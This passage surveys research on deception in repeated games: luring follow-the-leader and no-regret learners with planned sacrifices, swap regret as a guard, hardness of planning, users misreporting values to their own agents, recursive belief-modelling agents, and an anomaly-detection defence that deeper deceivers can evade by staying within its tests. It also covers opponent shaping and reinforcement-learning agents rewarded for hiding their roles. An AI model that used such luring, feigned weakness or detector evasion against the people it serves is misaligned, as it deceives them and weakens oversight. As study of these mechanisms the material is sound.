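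The target, though, earns nothing in any round against the alternating sequence, whereas he would have averaged about 0.5 against the announced coin. The deception bonus measures only the deceiver's gain, so it can be near zero even when the target is harmed.

The next game is matching pennies with an extra column, Right, which gives the target a tiny but certain profit:

| | Target: Left | Target: Middle | Target: Right |
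|---|---|---|---|
| **Deceiver: Top** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, tiny |
| **Deceiver: Bottom** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, tiny |

If she announces a fair coin, he takes the tiny profit and she earns 0, which is her Stackelberg value. Now let her alternate again, starting with Bottom:

| Round | Score of Left | Score of Middle | Score of Right | He plays | She plays | She earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
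| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Left | Bottom | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | tiny | Middle | Top | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | tiny | Right | Bottom | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | tiny | Middle | Top | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | tiny | Right | Bottom | 0 |

The last two rows repeat for the rest of the match, so she earns 51 over 100 rounds. She never loses a round, and no other move would have earned her more in any of them. She still misleads him, because each time she plays Bottom against Right, she tips his tally towards Bottom, and in the next round she plays Top.

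Losing early and deceiving can therefore occur separately, though they are easy to conflate because the pool hustler does both. An observer who looks only for thrown games will miss an agent that deceives without losing any.

The bonus can also be as large as we like. Ahmadi and colleagues add a third row to the second game. If she plays it while he plays Right, she gains B and he loses B. Otherwise the row pays nothing. She plays Bottom, then Top, then the new row. With B = 1,000, she earns at least 1,099 over 100 rounds, while the best announced mixture earns her almost nothing. She can collect B only once, because the loss lowers Right's score too much for him to play it again.

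Some lures take far longer to set up. In another of their games, the target makes an exploitable move only when the scores of all his other moves cancel exactly, which is very rare because the payoffs are distinct prime numbers. With only five moves and the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19, the deceiver needs 12,900 rounds of preparation before she can collect a single prize, and no short repeating pattern earns her anything.

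### Finding the best sequence

Since the order of past moves doesn't affect a count-based target, the deceiver doesn't have to compare whole sequences. Let V(c) be the most she can have earned by the time her moves have reached the counts c. The last move she played must be one of her available moves, i, so

V(c) = maxᵢ [V(c with one fewer i) + u(i, his reply to those earlier counts)].

She fills in a table of these values, from one round up to T. She then takes the best entry whose counts add up to T and traces the sequence backwards from there. This method is called dynamic programming. With two moves and 100 rounds, the table has about 5,000 entries, while there are roughly 10³⁰ possible sequences.

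The running time grows in proportion to k_A² × k_B × T^(k_A), where k_A and k_B are the numbers of moves available to her and to the target, and T is the number of rounds. Because k_A is an exponent, the method soon becomes impractical as her number of moves grows. If she had ten moves, the same 100 rounds would need a table of about 47 trillion entries.

Against a target with a short memory, she can instead keep track of her last m moves. This takes time proportional to k_A^(m+2) × k_B × T, which is practical for m = 3 but infeasible for m = 50. For longer memories, Ahmadi and colleagues give a strategy that earns at least half the optimal payoff when her payoffs are never negative.

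The method divides the match into blocks of m rounds. The best plan earns at least half its total in either the odd-numbered blocks or the even-numbered ones, so the player can give up earnings in every other block and use it only to fill the target's memory. She finds the sequence of 2m moves that earns the most in its second half, however much she loses in the first half, and repeats it. She also checks whether to start with a luring block or an earning block. For a fixed number of available moves, the computing time grows only polynomially with m. This is about as close as the theory comes to a general-purpose luring strategy.

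She may not know his exact rule, only that it belongs to a list of N count-based rules, each with memory m. She can then prepare the best lure-and-collect sequence for each rule and choose among the sequences with a "multi-armed bandit" algorithm, which tries them all and shifts towards those with higher payoffs. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Ahmadi and colleagues guarantee her half the best possible total against his actual rule, minus an amount that grows like √(N × m × T). They also assume a blank move that gives both players zero, which she could use to clear his memory.

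The shortfall per round disappears in a long match, but the factor of one half remains. Early on, she will try lures that don't suit this target. An observer would then see sacrifices, failed experiments and ordinary losses mixed together.

In large games, a deceiver may be unable to find a good plan even if it knows the target's rule. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that getting within any constant factor of the best total against follow-the-leader is NP-hard, even in zero-sum games, so no efficient algorithm can do it in general unless P = NP. Getting within T^α of the best total is also NP-hard for any constant α between 0 and 1.

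The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a game. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and solving it means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. In the game, the deceiver has a "true" move and a "false" move for each variable, plus a move called Done. The target exposes himself to an enormous loss only if her earlier moves have set every variable exactly once and satisfied every clause. A program that could always find a nearly optimal deception would therefore solve the puzzle.

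This is a worst-case result about games with many moves and one huge prize. It doesn't protect a target in a game with three moves, where the dynamic program works well. A deceiver who can't find the best sequence may still find a profitable one. Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether the zero-sum problem stays hard when the payoffs are whole numbers that are small relative to the length of the match.

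### Luring or merely predicting?

Ahmadi and colleagues generated random games to see how large the bonus is in games that weren't designed to illustrate it. They drew each payoff uniformly between −1 and 1 and computed the best sequence against follow-the-leader, running 500 trials for each point on their graphs. One set of trials varied the number of moves in matches of 25 rounds, and the other varied the number of rounds in games with three moves.

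The average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in general-sum games, where it was consistently low. It rose with the number of moves in zero-sum games but stayed roughly flat in general-sum games. In both, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds. Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that deception tends to bring large gains in competitive settings but adds little where the players could cooperate.

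Much of the zero-sum bonus may also come from the target's predictability. Follow-the-leader is deterministic, so the deceiver always knows the target's next move and can pick the best reply. In matching pennies, she wins every round this way, which gives her a bonus of one penny per round without planning ahead or planting a false expectation. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that when more moves are available, she is more likely to have a very good reply to each of his, which she can exploit because he is deterministic.

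A rough calculation shows how much she could gain from prediction alone. In the first round the target has no history, so he plays the leftmost column. In a random game with n moves each, her best reply earns (n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, which is 0.5 for three moves and 0.82 for ten, while the value of such a game averages zero. She will earn less in later rounds, because he then picks columns that have done well against her. But prediction alone still produces a bonus that grows with the number of moves, as the bonus in the experiments did. Ahmadi and colleagues report no results for a greedy player who only predicts and best-responds, so we don't know how much of the bonus comes from luring.

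In some games, a lure could gain almost nothing. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) studies symmetric zero-sum games like rock-paper-scissors, in which each round is a win, a tie or a loss and every move beats at least one other and loses to at least one other. The player starts without knowing which moves beat which and never sees a payoff, yet she wins nearly every round against follow-the-leader. She fails to win at most on the order of 3ⁿ + n⁴ log(nr) rounds, where n is the number of moves and r the total number of rounds. A win is the best possible result of a round, so a lure could improve only on the rounds she doesn't win.

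In a sense, she does lose some rounds on purpose while she learns the game. She repeats each move until the target must answer with something that beats it, and notes what he played. With three moves, this takes 14 rounds. She is exploring, though, and wouldn't need those rounds if she knew the rules.

Blum and Dutz also describe a target who commits the gambler's fallacy. He thinks his opponent's least-used move is overdue and plays the best response to it. She finds the move that beats that response and keeps playing it, and never plays the one he is waiting for. She wins every round from round 3n onwards. Unlike the matching-pennies player, she has to maintain his false expectation to keep winning, but she loses no rounds by doing so.

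### Regret, and what it protects

A target can make himself harder to predict by randomising, and a large family of algorithms does this while guaranteeing low regret. A learner's regret is how much more he would have earned by playing the best single move in every round against the moves his opponent actually made. A learner is no-regret if his regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so his average regret per round approaches zero.

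Follow-the-leader doesn't have this property. The matching-pennies player above beats it in all T rounds, but the target would have at least broken even by either always playing Heads or always playing Tails, whichever was better. His regret is therefore at least T.

Multiplicative weights, also called Hedge, is a standard no-regret algorithm. It gives each move a probability proportional to e^(η × score), where the step size η determines how strongly the learner reacts to the scores. The algorithm becomes follow-the-leader when η is very large, while a single round barely changes the learner's behaviour when η is small.

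In zero-sum games, any no-regret learner is safe on average. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) give a short proof in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*. The frequencies with which the deceiver plays each move over T rounds form a mixed strategy, and by von Neumann's theorem some reply holds that strategy to the value of the game or less. The learner does almost as well as if he had played this reply throughout, so she earns at most T times the value, plus an amount that, per round, shrinks to zero as T grows. This bound holds whatever the order of her moves.

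She can still make a small but worthwhile gain against an opponent who uses multiplicative weights. Suppose they play matching pennies and she alternates Heads and Tails. In the first round he is equally likely to play either side, so she breaks even on average. Her Heads makes him slightly more likely to play the reply that beats Heads. She then plays Tails, which gains her about η, his learning rate, on average and makes his scores equal again. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* shows that gains of this size are possible. Over 10,000 rounds with η = 0.01, she makes about 50 pennies, compared with 10,000 against follow-the-leader.

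*No Coin Left Behind* (2026) divides such gains into two kinds. She earns an "active" surplus by exploiting the learner's delay in reacting, as in the alternating example, and a "passive" surplus by playing a fixed minimax strategy while he is still learning to avoid his bad moves. Both kinds appeared in a random zero-sum game with 30 moves a side. The passive kind involves no deception, since she could announce her strategy and collect the same amount.

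A learner that acts on noisy scores can still be exploited. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, find that the surplus can still grow in proportion to √T at the usual learning rate, where T is the number of rounds. With that growth, a match four times as long doubles the total surplus but halves the surplus per round.

Against a no-regret learner in a zero-sum game, luring can add only a little to what a player earns by prediction, and the gain per round shrinks toward zero as the match gets longer. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) considers a player who predicts the learner's current probabilities and takes the best payoff available in each round. She earns at least the value of the game every time. The learner's regret guarantee caps the total that any plan could earn above that value, so planned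 sacrifices could add no more than the cap. This bound isn't useful for the random-game experiments, because follow-the-leader's regret can grow in proportion to the length of the match.

### A long con that ordinary regret misses

Outside zero-sum games, planning ahead can earn far more, even against learners with no regret. Deng and colleagues prove it with this game, in which 0.01 stands in for a small number that they tie to the learner's accuracy:

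| | Target: Left | Target: Middle | Target: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deceiver: Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Deceiver: Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

She wants to play Bottom while he plays Right. If she announces that she will play Bottom with a probability above one half, he prefers Middle and she gets −2. If she announces a lower probability, she averages at most 0 whichever column he plays. Her Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

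Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds and he follows the leader. She plays Top for the first 500. He stays on Left, and at the halfway point his scores are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. She then plays Bottom for the rest of the match. Left loses a point per round and falls below Right after six rounds. Middle is now his best reply and gains a point per round, but it starts too far behind to catch up before the match ends. He spends the last 494 rounds on Right, and she earns 988.

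She gives up nothing in the first half, because both rows pay her 0 while he plays Left. Those rounds leave him with 500 outdated observations that count against Middle. Her timing also matters, because in round 1,001 Middle would draw level with Right, he would switch to it, and she would start losing 2 per round.

Deng and colleagues show that the same plan works against every mean-based learner. A learner is mean-based if he gives very little probability to any move whose score has fallen well behind another's. Examples include multiplicative weights and common variants of EXP3, which learns only from the payoffs of the moves it plays. Against any such learner, she earns about 1 per round, while honest play earns 0.

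Ordinary regret barely reflects the swindle. In the 1,000-round example, the target's total is −1, and his best single move would have earned him 0, so his regret is 1. He could have noticed the problem by checking which move would have been better in the rounds when he played Right. She played Bottom in all of those rounds, so Middle would have earned him 494.

This more demanding measure, called swap regret, groups the rounds by the move the learner played and adds up how much he would have gained by switching to the best alternative in each group. In the example it is 495. The extra point comes from replacing Left with Right. A no-swap-regret learner keeps this total small relative to the number of rounds.

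If the target has almost no swap regret, the deceiver can't average noticeably more than her Stackelberg value. Her moves in all the rounds where he played Right can be treated as a mixed strategy, and his low swap regret means that Right must be close to a best response to it. The Stackelberg value is by definition the most she can earn from a mixed strategy to which he best-responds, so she can't average noticeably more than that in these rounds. The same is true of the rounds where he played any other move, and so of the whole match.

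Deng and colleagues show that a no-regret learner with only two moves also has no swap regret, so a con like this one needs a learner with at least three. Against a no-swap-regret learner, the best plan in the long run is to play the Stackelberg strategy in every round, as *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) points out, so the planner has no reason to deceive. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves a converse, that for any learner without low swap regret, there is some game in which a planner can beat the Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to the length of the match.

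According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the deceiver's advantage can shrink very slowly, so a match may end before the long-run guarantee helps much. The guarantee also requires stronger conditions than low swap regret in games with hidden types or several moves in sequence.

### When planning is too hard

Deng and colleagues worked out the deceiver's plan in the 1,000-round example. Finding such a plan in an arbitrary general-sum game is much harder. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* includes an early hardness result for targets who follow the leader. The proof uses the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. But the result concerns the difference between earning T and earning T − 1, which would hardly matter to a deceiver in a long match. It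 also leaves open whether no-regret learners are equally hard to plan against.

*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come close to the best plan against a learner that uses multiplicative weights. The shortfall can be proportional to the length of the match, even when the learner changes its behaviour very slowly. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the result in October 2026 to mean-based learners, under conditions on their learning rates. Allowing the planner to randomise doesn't help.

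Their construction suggests where the difficulty comes from. The planner has a collection of possible lures, each of which she must set up with moves that earn nothing before she can profit from it. Some pairs of lures conflict, because setting up both makes the learner favour an "alarm" move that pays her nothing. To earn a lot, she has to find a large set of lures that don't conflict, which is a known hard problem that a hustler with one trick and one victim doesn't face.

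### Misleading one's own agent

So far the deceiver has chosen every move herself. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study people who let learning software play for them, as advertisers do when they bid for space online. Each user tells her agent what the outcomes are worth to her, and the agents then play a repeated game, each keeping its regret low. A user can often do better by misreporting those values, even though the agent is acting on her behalf.

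In one game, the row player has a dominant strategy. If both users report their payoffs truthfully, the agents settle on it and she earns 2 per round. Suppose she instead tells her agent that one of her payoffs is 5 when it is really 1. Her agent then plays the dominated row half the time, which is a mistake given her real payoffs, but the other agent responds by more often playing the column she prefers. As she exaggerates further, her true average payoff approaches 3.5.

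The agent does its best with the numbers the user gives it, so its logs would contain no sign of an intention to lose. The user deliberately makes it play badly by reporting false numbers. Her false report works as a commitment, and Kolumbus and Nisan note that it lets her approach what she could earn by moving first in the Stackelberg game. They prove that a player with a dominant strategy has a reason to misreport whenever the Stackelberg outcome differs from the truthful equilibrium, provided she has enough freedom in what she can report.

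The other user can misreport too. When both do so in this game, their average payoffs approach 3 and 4, which is better for each than the truthful outcome. In a second example, misreporting leaves both users worse off. Two firms decide how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their combined output. Each firm has a true cost of 1/2 per unit. With truthful reports, each firm's agent produces 1/6 and each firm makes a profit of 1/36.

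If only the first firm lies, reporting a cost of 3/8, its agent raises production to 1/4. That is more than would be most profitable at the firm's real cost, given the other firm's output. But the second agent responds by cutting its output to 1/8, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. When both firms choose their reports strategically, each reports 2/5 and produces 1/5, and each firm's profit falls to 1/50.

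Kolumbus and Nisan remark that these agents have no theory of mind. Each agent follows its own rule for keeping regret low and doesn't try to reward, punish or mislead the other. To profit from a false report, a user has to understand how both her own agent and the other agent learn.

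## Agents that model what the opponent thinks of them

Kolumbus and Nisan's software agents played badly because their users gave them false numbers. An agent can also start losing on purpose on its own, without instructions to deceive. If it plans ahead, it can predict what its opponent will conclude from each move and find that a bad result now leads to better ones later. If it learns by trial and error, it may find the same behaviour without representing the opponent's beliefs.

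### Planning through someone else's beliefs

A planning agent can score each possible move in a repeated game as

value of a move = expected payoff this round + γ × expected value of the remaining rounds, given what the opponent will believe after seeing the move

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rounds count. If every move left the opponent with the same belief, the second term would be the same for every move, and the agent would choose the one with the best immediate payoff. When moves lead to different beliefs, a move with a lower immediate payoff can have a higher total. For the strong pool player facing the trusting target, throwing game 1 lowered the first term by 1.6 units and raised the second by 4.8.

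To calculate the second term, the agent needs a model of how the opponent's belief will change. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes a single agent that can't see the full state of its environment and assigns a probability to each possible state. The interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, adds the other agent's type to the unknowns, which includes its preferences and beliefs. Those beliefs may be about the first agent, so the definition is recursive. An agent's depth of mentalising is the number of layers of "I think that you think" in its opponent model, counted from −1.

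An agent at depth −1 has no opponent model. It chooses its next move based on its own preferences and what has happened so far, and it treats the other player's moves as part of the environment.

At depth 0, an agent assumes that the other player is at depth −1 and uses Bayes' rule to infer that player's preferences:

new belief(preferences) ∝ P(observed move | preferences) × old belief(preferences)

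The symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results so they add up to one. The trusting pool target reasons about skill this way.

At depth 1, an agent assumes that the other player is at depth 0, so it has to keep track of that player's belief as well:

new belief(preferences, other's new belief) ∝ P(observed move | preferences, other's old belief) × P(other's new belief | other's old belief, own last move) × old belief(preferences, other's old belief)

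The middle factor, which is new, describes how the agent's moves change the other player's beliefs, so the agent can search for a move that changes them to its advantage. A depth-2 agent models a depth-1 agent in the same way, and so on for greater depths.

Each agent in this hierarchy assumes that the other is shallower than itself. To model an equally deep or deeper opponent, it would have to model an agent that already contains a full model of it. A depth-0 agent therefore can't infer from any amount of evidence that the other player is trying to mislead it, because none of its hypotheses include that possibility.

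*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) uses this hierarchy to study deception. The journal version, *ℵ-IPOMDP*, appeared in February 2026 and sets four conditions for a deceptive strategy. It must reward the deceiver at least as well as any other strategy. The target must, for some period, consider a false type at least as likely as the true one. That false belief must lead the target to make a worse choice than it otherwise would. The deceiver must also mentalise more deeply than the target.

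It is debatable whether an agent must reason more deeply than its opponent to have a reason to lose early on purpose. In the pool example, the suspicious target understood exactly why a strong player might lose, and in equilibrium the strong player still threw a third of her first games. Deeper reasoning makes early losing more profitable, but an agent can have a reason to do it without that advantage.

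### Opening with the wrong row

Alon and colleagues simulated two games. The zero-sum one lasts 12 rounds and uses the three-column game in which Renault's informed player does best by revealing a little of what she knows. In state a, Left gives the row player 4 and Middle gives her 0, whichever row she plays, while Right gives her 2 if she plays Top and −2 if she plays Bottom. In Alon and colleagues' version, she knows the state only half the time, and both players learn their payoffs only at the end.

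An informed row player at depth −1 assumes the column player chooses at random. In state a, Top is then worth 2 on average and Bottom 2/3, so she plays Top. A depth-0 column player infers the state from her choice and plays Middle, which gives both players 0.

A depth-1 row player can predict this inference. In state a she opens with Bottom, and the column player concludes that the state is b. He moves to Left, which would hold her to 0 in state b. Because the state is actually a, she gains 4 and he loses 4.

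The depth −1 player estimates that opening with Bottom sacrifices 4/3, but the actual loss may be larger. Before he has seen any moves, the column player does best with Right, which concedes an average of 1 to the row players he considers possible, compared with 2 for Left or Middle. If he plays Right, the row player loses 2 with Bottom but would have won 2 with Top. Once he has moved to Left, she gets 4 from either row.

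The gap between the two players' rewards averaged 7 points per round, and the maximum possible was 8. She would get an average gap of 7 by losing 2 points in the first round and winning 4 in each of the other eleven. Her own average would then be 3.5 points per round, whereas Renault's plan guarantees her only 1 per round against an opponent who knows her strategy.

The row player's opening move is close to throwing a game, because she makes a worse move than she could in order to mislead the column player. This can backfire against a depth-2 column player, who expects the trick, infers the true state from her move, and plays Right, which wins him 2 per round. The depth-1 row player has no hypothesis that explains his behaviour, so she attributes it to random error and keeps losing.

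### Opening with a generous offer

The other game is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they divide the money as proposed. Otherwise, both get nothing for that round.

The depth-0 receiver considers three types of sender. One makes offers at random. The other two are greedy, but one will settle for keeping 0.1 of the money and the other for 0.5. Greedy senders at depth −1 start by offering almost nothing and offer more after a refusal, so a receiver who recognises one keeps refusing until the offers stop improving.

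The receiver therefore gives up earnings in early rounds to earn more in later ones, even at depth 0. Alon and colleagues count this as deception under their definition, but it looks more like ordinary hard bargaining, because the depth −1 sender has no beliefs about the receiver that his refusals could distort.

Refusals don't influence a random sender, so a receiver who faces one does best by accepting every offer. A depth-1 sender exploits this by starting with a fairly high offer. Such an offer would be unlikely from a greedy sender, so the receiver concludes that she is random. She then cuts her offers sharply. A random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, so the low ones are still consistent with his belief, and he keeps accepting them. He gets about 0.1 per round, compared with an average of 0.5 from a sender who really was random. She keeps between 40% and 70%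 more than he expects, depending on the minimum she will settle for.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* describes the sender's opening as a gambit in which she gives something up at first. How much she gives up is unclear. She keeps less of the first unit than she would like, but a receiver who recognised her as greedy would probably have refused a low first offer, leaving her with nothing. She misleads the receiver about whether refusing will have any effect, not about her skill.

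The trick works only if the receiver considers possible some type of sender that he would treat more generously than he would treat her. In these simulations, that type is the random sender. If he had never considered random senders, she would have needed another type worth imitating.

Alon and colleagues did not program the depth-1 agents to deceive, but did give them an accurate model of the target, including how random his choices are. The simulations therefore show that a planner with such a model can find deception, but not how often an agent would find it if it had to learn the model from scratch.

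### Noticing that the model has failed

A shallow agent can't work out what a deeper one is doing, but it can notice when its own predictions fail. Alon and colleagues add an "ℵ-mechanism" that runs two tests against every type the agent knows. (ℵ, or aleph, is their label for the types it can't model.)

The first test checks whether the opponent's moves are typical of the type. In the ultimatum game, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of offers from each type of sender and compresses them with gzip, a file-compression program. It also compresses the sequence of offers it has received. Repetitive sequences compress well, so a long run of identical low offers stands out from the simulated offers of a random sender. In the zero-sum game, the agent compares how often the opponent has played each move with how often that type should have played it.

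The second test compares the agent's total winnings with the totals it would expect against that type. A sender can make her offers look irregular, but if they are all low, the receiver will still earn less than he would from a random sender.

If a type fails either test, the agent rules it out for the rest of the match. Once it has ruled out every type, it stops relying on its opponent model and switches to a fallback policy. In the zero-sum game, it plays the row or column with the best worst-case result. In the ultimatum game, it refuses all further offers, a policy called a "grim trigger". This hurts the receiver too, but it gives a sender who can predict it a reason to avoid triggering it.

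The depth-1 sender still pretends to be random, but she has to vary her offers and include some higher ones. With one pair of sensitivity settings, the defence reduced the ratio of her total winnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. However, the receiver can narrow this gap without earning more himself. His average per round depends on who he is facing:

| Sender | Without the defence | With the defence |
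|---|---|---|
| Deceiver who will settle for 0.1 | About 0.1 | Higher with most settings, and about 0.2 with the best |
| Deceiver who insists on 0.5 | About 0.1 | Below 0.1, except with the least sensitive settings |
| Truly random sender | 0.5 | About 0.4 with the least sensitive settings, and lower with stricter ones |

The more demanding deceiver can't make offers high enough to pass the tests and still profit, so she sets off the grim trigger quickly and both players earn little. This might deter her from playing at all, but it doesn't compensate a receiver who is already in the game.

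False alarms are a serious problem. The chance that the receiver would wrongly stop dealing with a random sender was below one half with the least sensitive settings but approached certainty with the strictest. No single pair of settings was best against all three senders. Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the pass-or-fail result with a measure of how well each type fits, so that a small mismatch wouldn't make the receiver stop dealing with the sender.

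In the zero-sum game, they gave the defence to the depth-1 row player, who was losing to the depth-2 column player. The payoffs are hidden until the end, so she can use only the first test, which detects that he isn't playing as a depth-0 player would. She then switches to the row with the better worst case, which is the honest row, and he responds with the column that gives both of them 0. She stops losing 2 per round, but Renault's plan would have guaranteed her an average of 1.

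A still deeper opponent can simulate the tests and stay just inside their limits. The depth-1 sender already does this in the ultimatum game, where the defence gives her a reason to imitate randomness better but doesn't make her reveal her type. Alon and colleagues expect the defence to work similarly against deeper senders, but leave that to future work. The target could instead increase his depth of mentalising, though this might start a resource-intensive arms race.

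A pool hustler can also defeat this defence by losing as often as a weak player would, which passes both tests until the stakes rise. If there is only one large game, the target loses his money before the tests can detect anything unusual. The winnings test also reacts when the target wins suspiciously large amounts, so it might catch a hustler who loses too readily, but not one who imitates a weak player accurately. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that their defence should also account for a last-minute betrayal.

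### Shaping how the opponent learns

A learning agent can influence its opponent without modelling beliefs. In opponent shaping, the agent accounts for how its behaviour will affect what the opponent learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced an early method, LOLA.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' strategies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total rewards. A naive learner adjusts its own numbers in whatever direction increases its reward, as though the other agent's strategy were fixed:

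change in θ₁ = δ × ∇₁V₁

Here δ is the size of the learning step, and ∇₁ measures how quickly a quantity changes with θ₁. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase the reward it will get after the other agent has taken its own naive learning step, whose size is η. To a first approximation, this adds a second term:

change in θ₁ = δ × ∇₁V₁ + δη × (∇₂V₁)ᵀ(∇₁∇₂V₂)

The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's strategy. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's strategy affects the direction in which agent 2 learns.

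In Conitzer's game, Down always gives player 1 1 point less than Up. Let x be the probability that player 1 plays Down and y the probability that player 2 plays Right. Then V₁ = 1 + 2y − x and V₂ = 1 − x − y + 2xy. A naive player 1 lowers x, because V₁ falls as x rises. For a LOLA player, the change in x is δ × (−1 + 4η). The −1 is what she immediately loses by playing Down. The 4 is the product of two effects. V₁ rises by 2 for each unit of y, and each unit of x pushes player 2's learning towards Right at a rate of 2. If η is above 1/4, player 1 learns to play Down more often, even though it always lowers her immediate payoff, because player 2 then learns to play Right.

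This is the same kind of deliberate loss as playing Down for 50 rounds to influence an opponent who counts moves. But LOLA looks ahead by only one of the opponent's learning steps, so it doesn't plan to encourage Right for 50 rounds and then switch to Up.

Foerster and colleagues mainly present LOLA as a way to get agents to cooperate. They tested it in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Two naive learners averaged about −2 each, while two LOLA agents averaged about −1.04, usually by learning tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. When a LOLA agent faced a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner averaged −1.54, which was still better than the naive learner would have done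 against another naive learner.

Looking one level further ahead didn't help in the LOLA experiments. An agent that anticipated LOLA's learning steps averaged −1.17 against a LOLA agent, worse than the −1.04 that a LOLA agent averaged against another LOLA agent. The player that reasoned more deeply had the advantage in both of Alon and colleagues' games, but there it had an accurate model of an opponent that couldn't adapt to being deceived.

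In repeated matching pennies, pairs of LOLA agents settled on playing each side half the time. Foerster and colleagues suggest that each agent predicts that exploiting a small bias in the other would leave itself easier to exploit after the other's next learning step. Against other learning algorithms, LOLA ranked near the middle in this game but first in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Learning over a whole match

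*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) introduces M-FOS, a method that removes the limit of one learning step by adding a second game, or "meta-game", on top of the ordinary one. Each step of the meta-game is an entire episode of the ordinary game, during which both agents' strategies stay fixed. Between episodes, the M-FOS agent chooses its next strategy while the opponent updates its own in the usual way. The reward for each step is the M-FOS agent's total reward from that episode, and training aims to maximize the sum over the whole series of episodes.

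Suppose an agent loses 2 points in each of the first 10 episodes and as a result wins 1 point in each of the next 90, for a total of 70 points. M-FOS trains on that total, so training reinforces the early losses along with the later wins. M-FOS doesn't require the opponent's learning rule or a calculation of how the opponent's updates would change, because it can try different strategies and keep those that lead to higher totals.

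The agent also needs a way to tell early episodes from late ones. M-FOS can use a record of the previous episode to choose its next strategy. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) describes a simpler method, the Good Shepherd, in which a single agent without memory updates only after the full series. Such an agent can find one strategy that the opponent will respond to favourably, rather like a Stackelberg leader. But it can't deliberately lose the early episodes and win the late ones if it can't tell them apart.

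*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) reports that M-FOS agents trained against naive learners commonly exploit them, while two M-FOS agents trained together learn to reciprocate. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an example in which an M-FOS agent begins with tit-for-tat to encourage a naive learner to cooperate. When the learner cooperates, the M-FOS agent earns 1 point less per round by cooperating than it would by defecting, so it gives up some immediate reward to influence the learner.

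Foerster and colleagues' experiments and these accounts of M-FOS show shaping in general, but none describes an agent that pretends to be weaker than it is and then reveals its full ability. Training with M-FOS can reward that strategy, but the prisoner's dilemma offers little opportunity for it because neither player has any hidden skill.

### Rewarding an agent for misleading others

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) rewarded deception directly. Their game, Rescue the General, takes place on a grid that each player can see only part of. In the main version, four blue players try to drag a general to the edge of the map, a red player tries to find and shoot the general first, and a green player collects wood. Only red can see other players' roles, so the blue players must cooperate without knowing who is on their team.

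The researchers trained red both with and without a deception bonus. The bonus depends on how an action should affect an observer's belief, assuming that the observer uses Bayes' rule:

ρ = (probability that a player with the agent's true role would take this action) / (average probability of the action, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each role is)

bonus = −log ρ

If red would take an action 10% of the time and the average player would take it 40% of the time, ρ is 1/4. Observers who see the action should divide their probability that the player is red by four, and the agent gets a bonus of log 4, or about 1.4 before scaling. An action that suggests the player is red carries a penalty. To estimate ρ, the agent must predict how its action would look to others given what they have seen. Aitchison and colleagues stop at this level of modelling, citing earlier simulations in which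 deeper recursion brought little benefit.

The bonus made red much better at hiding its role. Blue players assigned an average probability of 0.617 to other players' true roles, compared with 0.707 when red trained without the bonus. They would have averaged 0.659 by ignoring everything they saw and using only the number of players in each role, so their observations misled them.

Red's results improved much less. Its average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, where −10 means blue rescued the general. The difference appeared only at the end of training, and blue eventually succeeded about as often as before. Aitchison and colleagues did four training runs for each condition.

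Without the bonus, red didn't learn to hide its role. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may have been less useful in this game than they expected, or that an effective form of it was too hard to discover. The green player became increasingly deceptive even without a bonus. The researchers suspect that red was pretending to be green, so green had to avoid looking green to escape attacks from blue.

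This is evidence that training can produce agents that account for other players' beliefs when they plan, but not that it teaches them to lose early on purpose. Roles change at random from one game to the next, so red has no reason to lose one game to win another. Because the bonus rewards red for misleading others whether or not this helps it win, the red agents are also weak evidence of what ordinary rewards would produce.

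### What training needs to contain

An agent trained on ordinary rewards will learn to lose early only if training gives it credit for the later games those losses helped it win. Discounting can weaken this credit even within a single long match. Foerster and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.96 in the prisoner's dilemma, so a point earned 50 rounds later counts for about 0.13 of a point now. Such an agent would give up 1 point now for a gain 50 rounds later only if it expected to gain at least 7.7 points.

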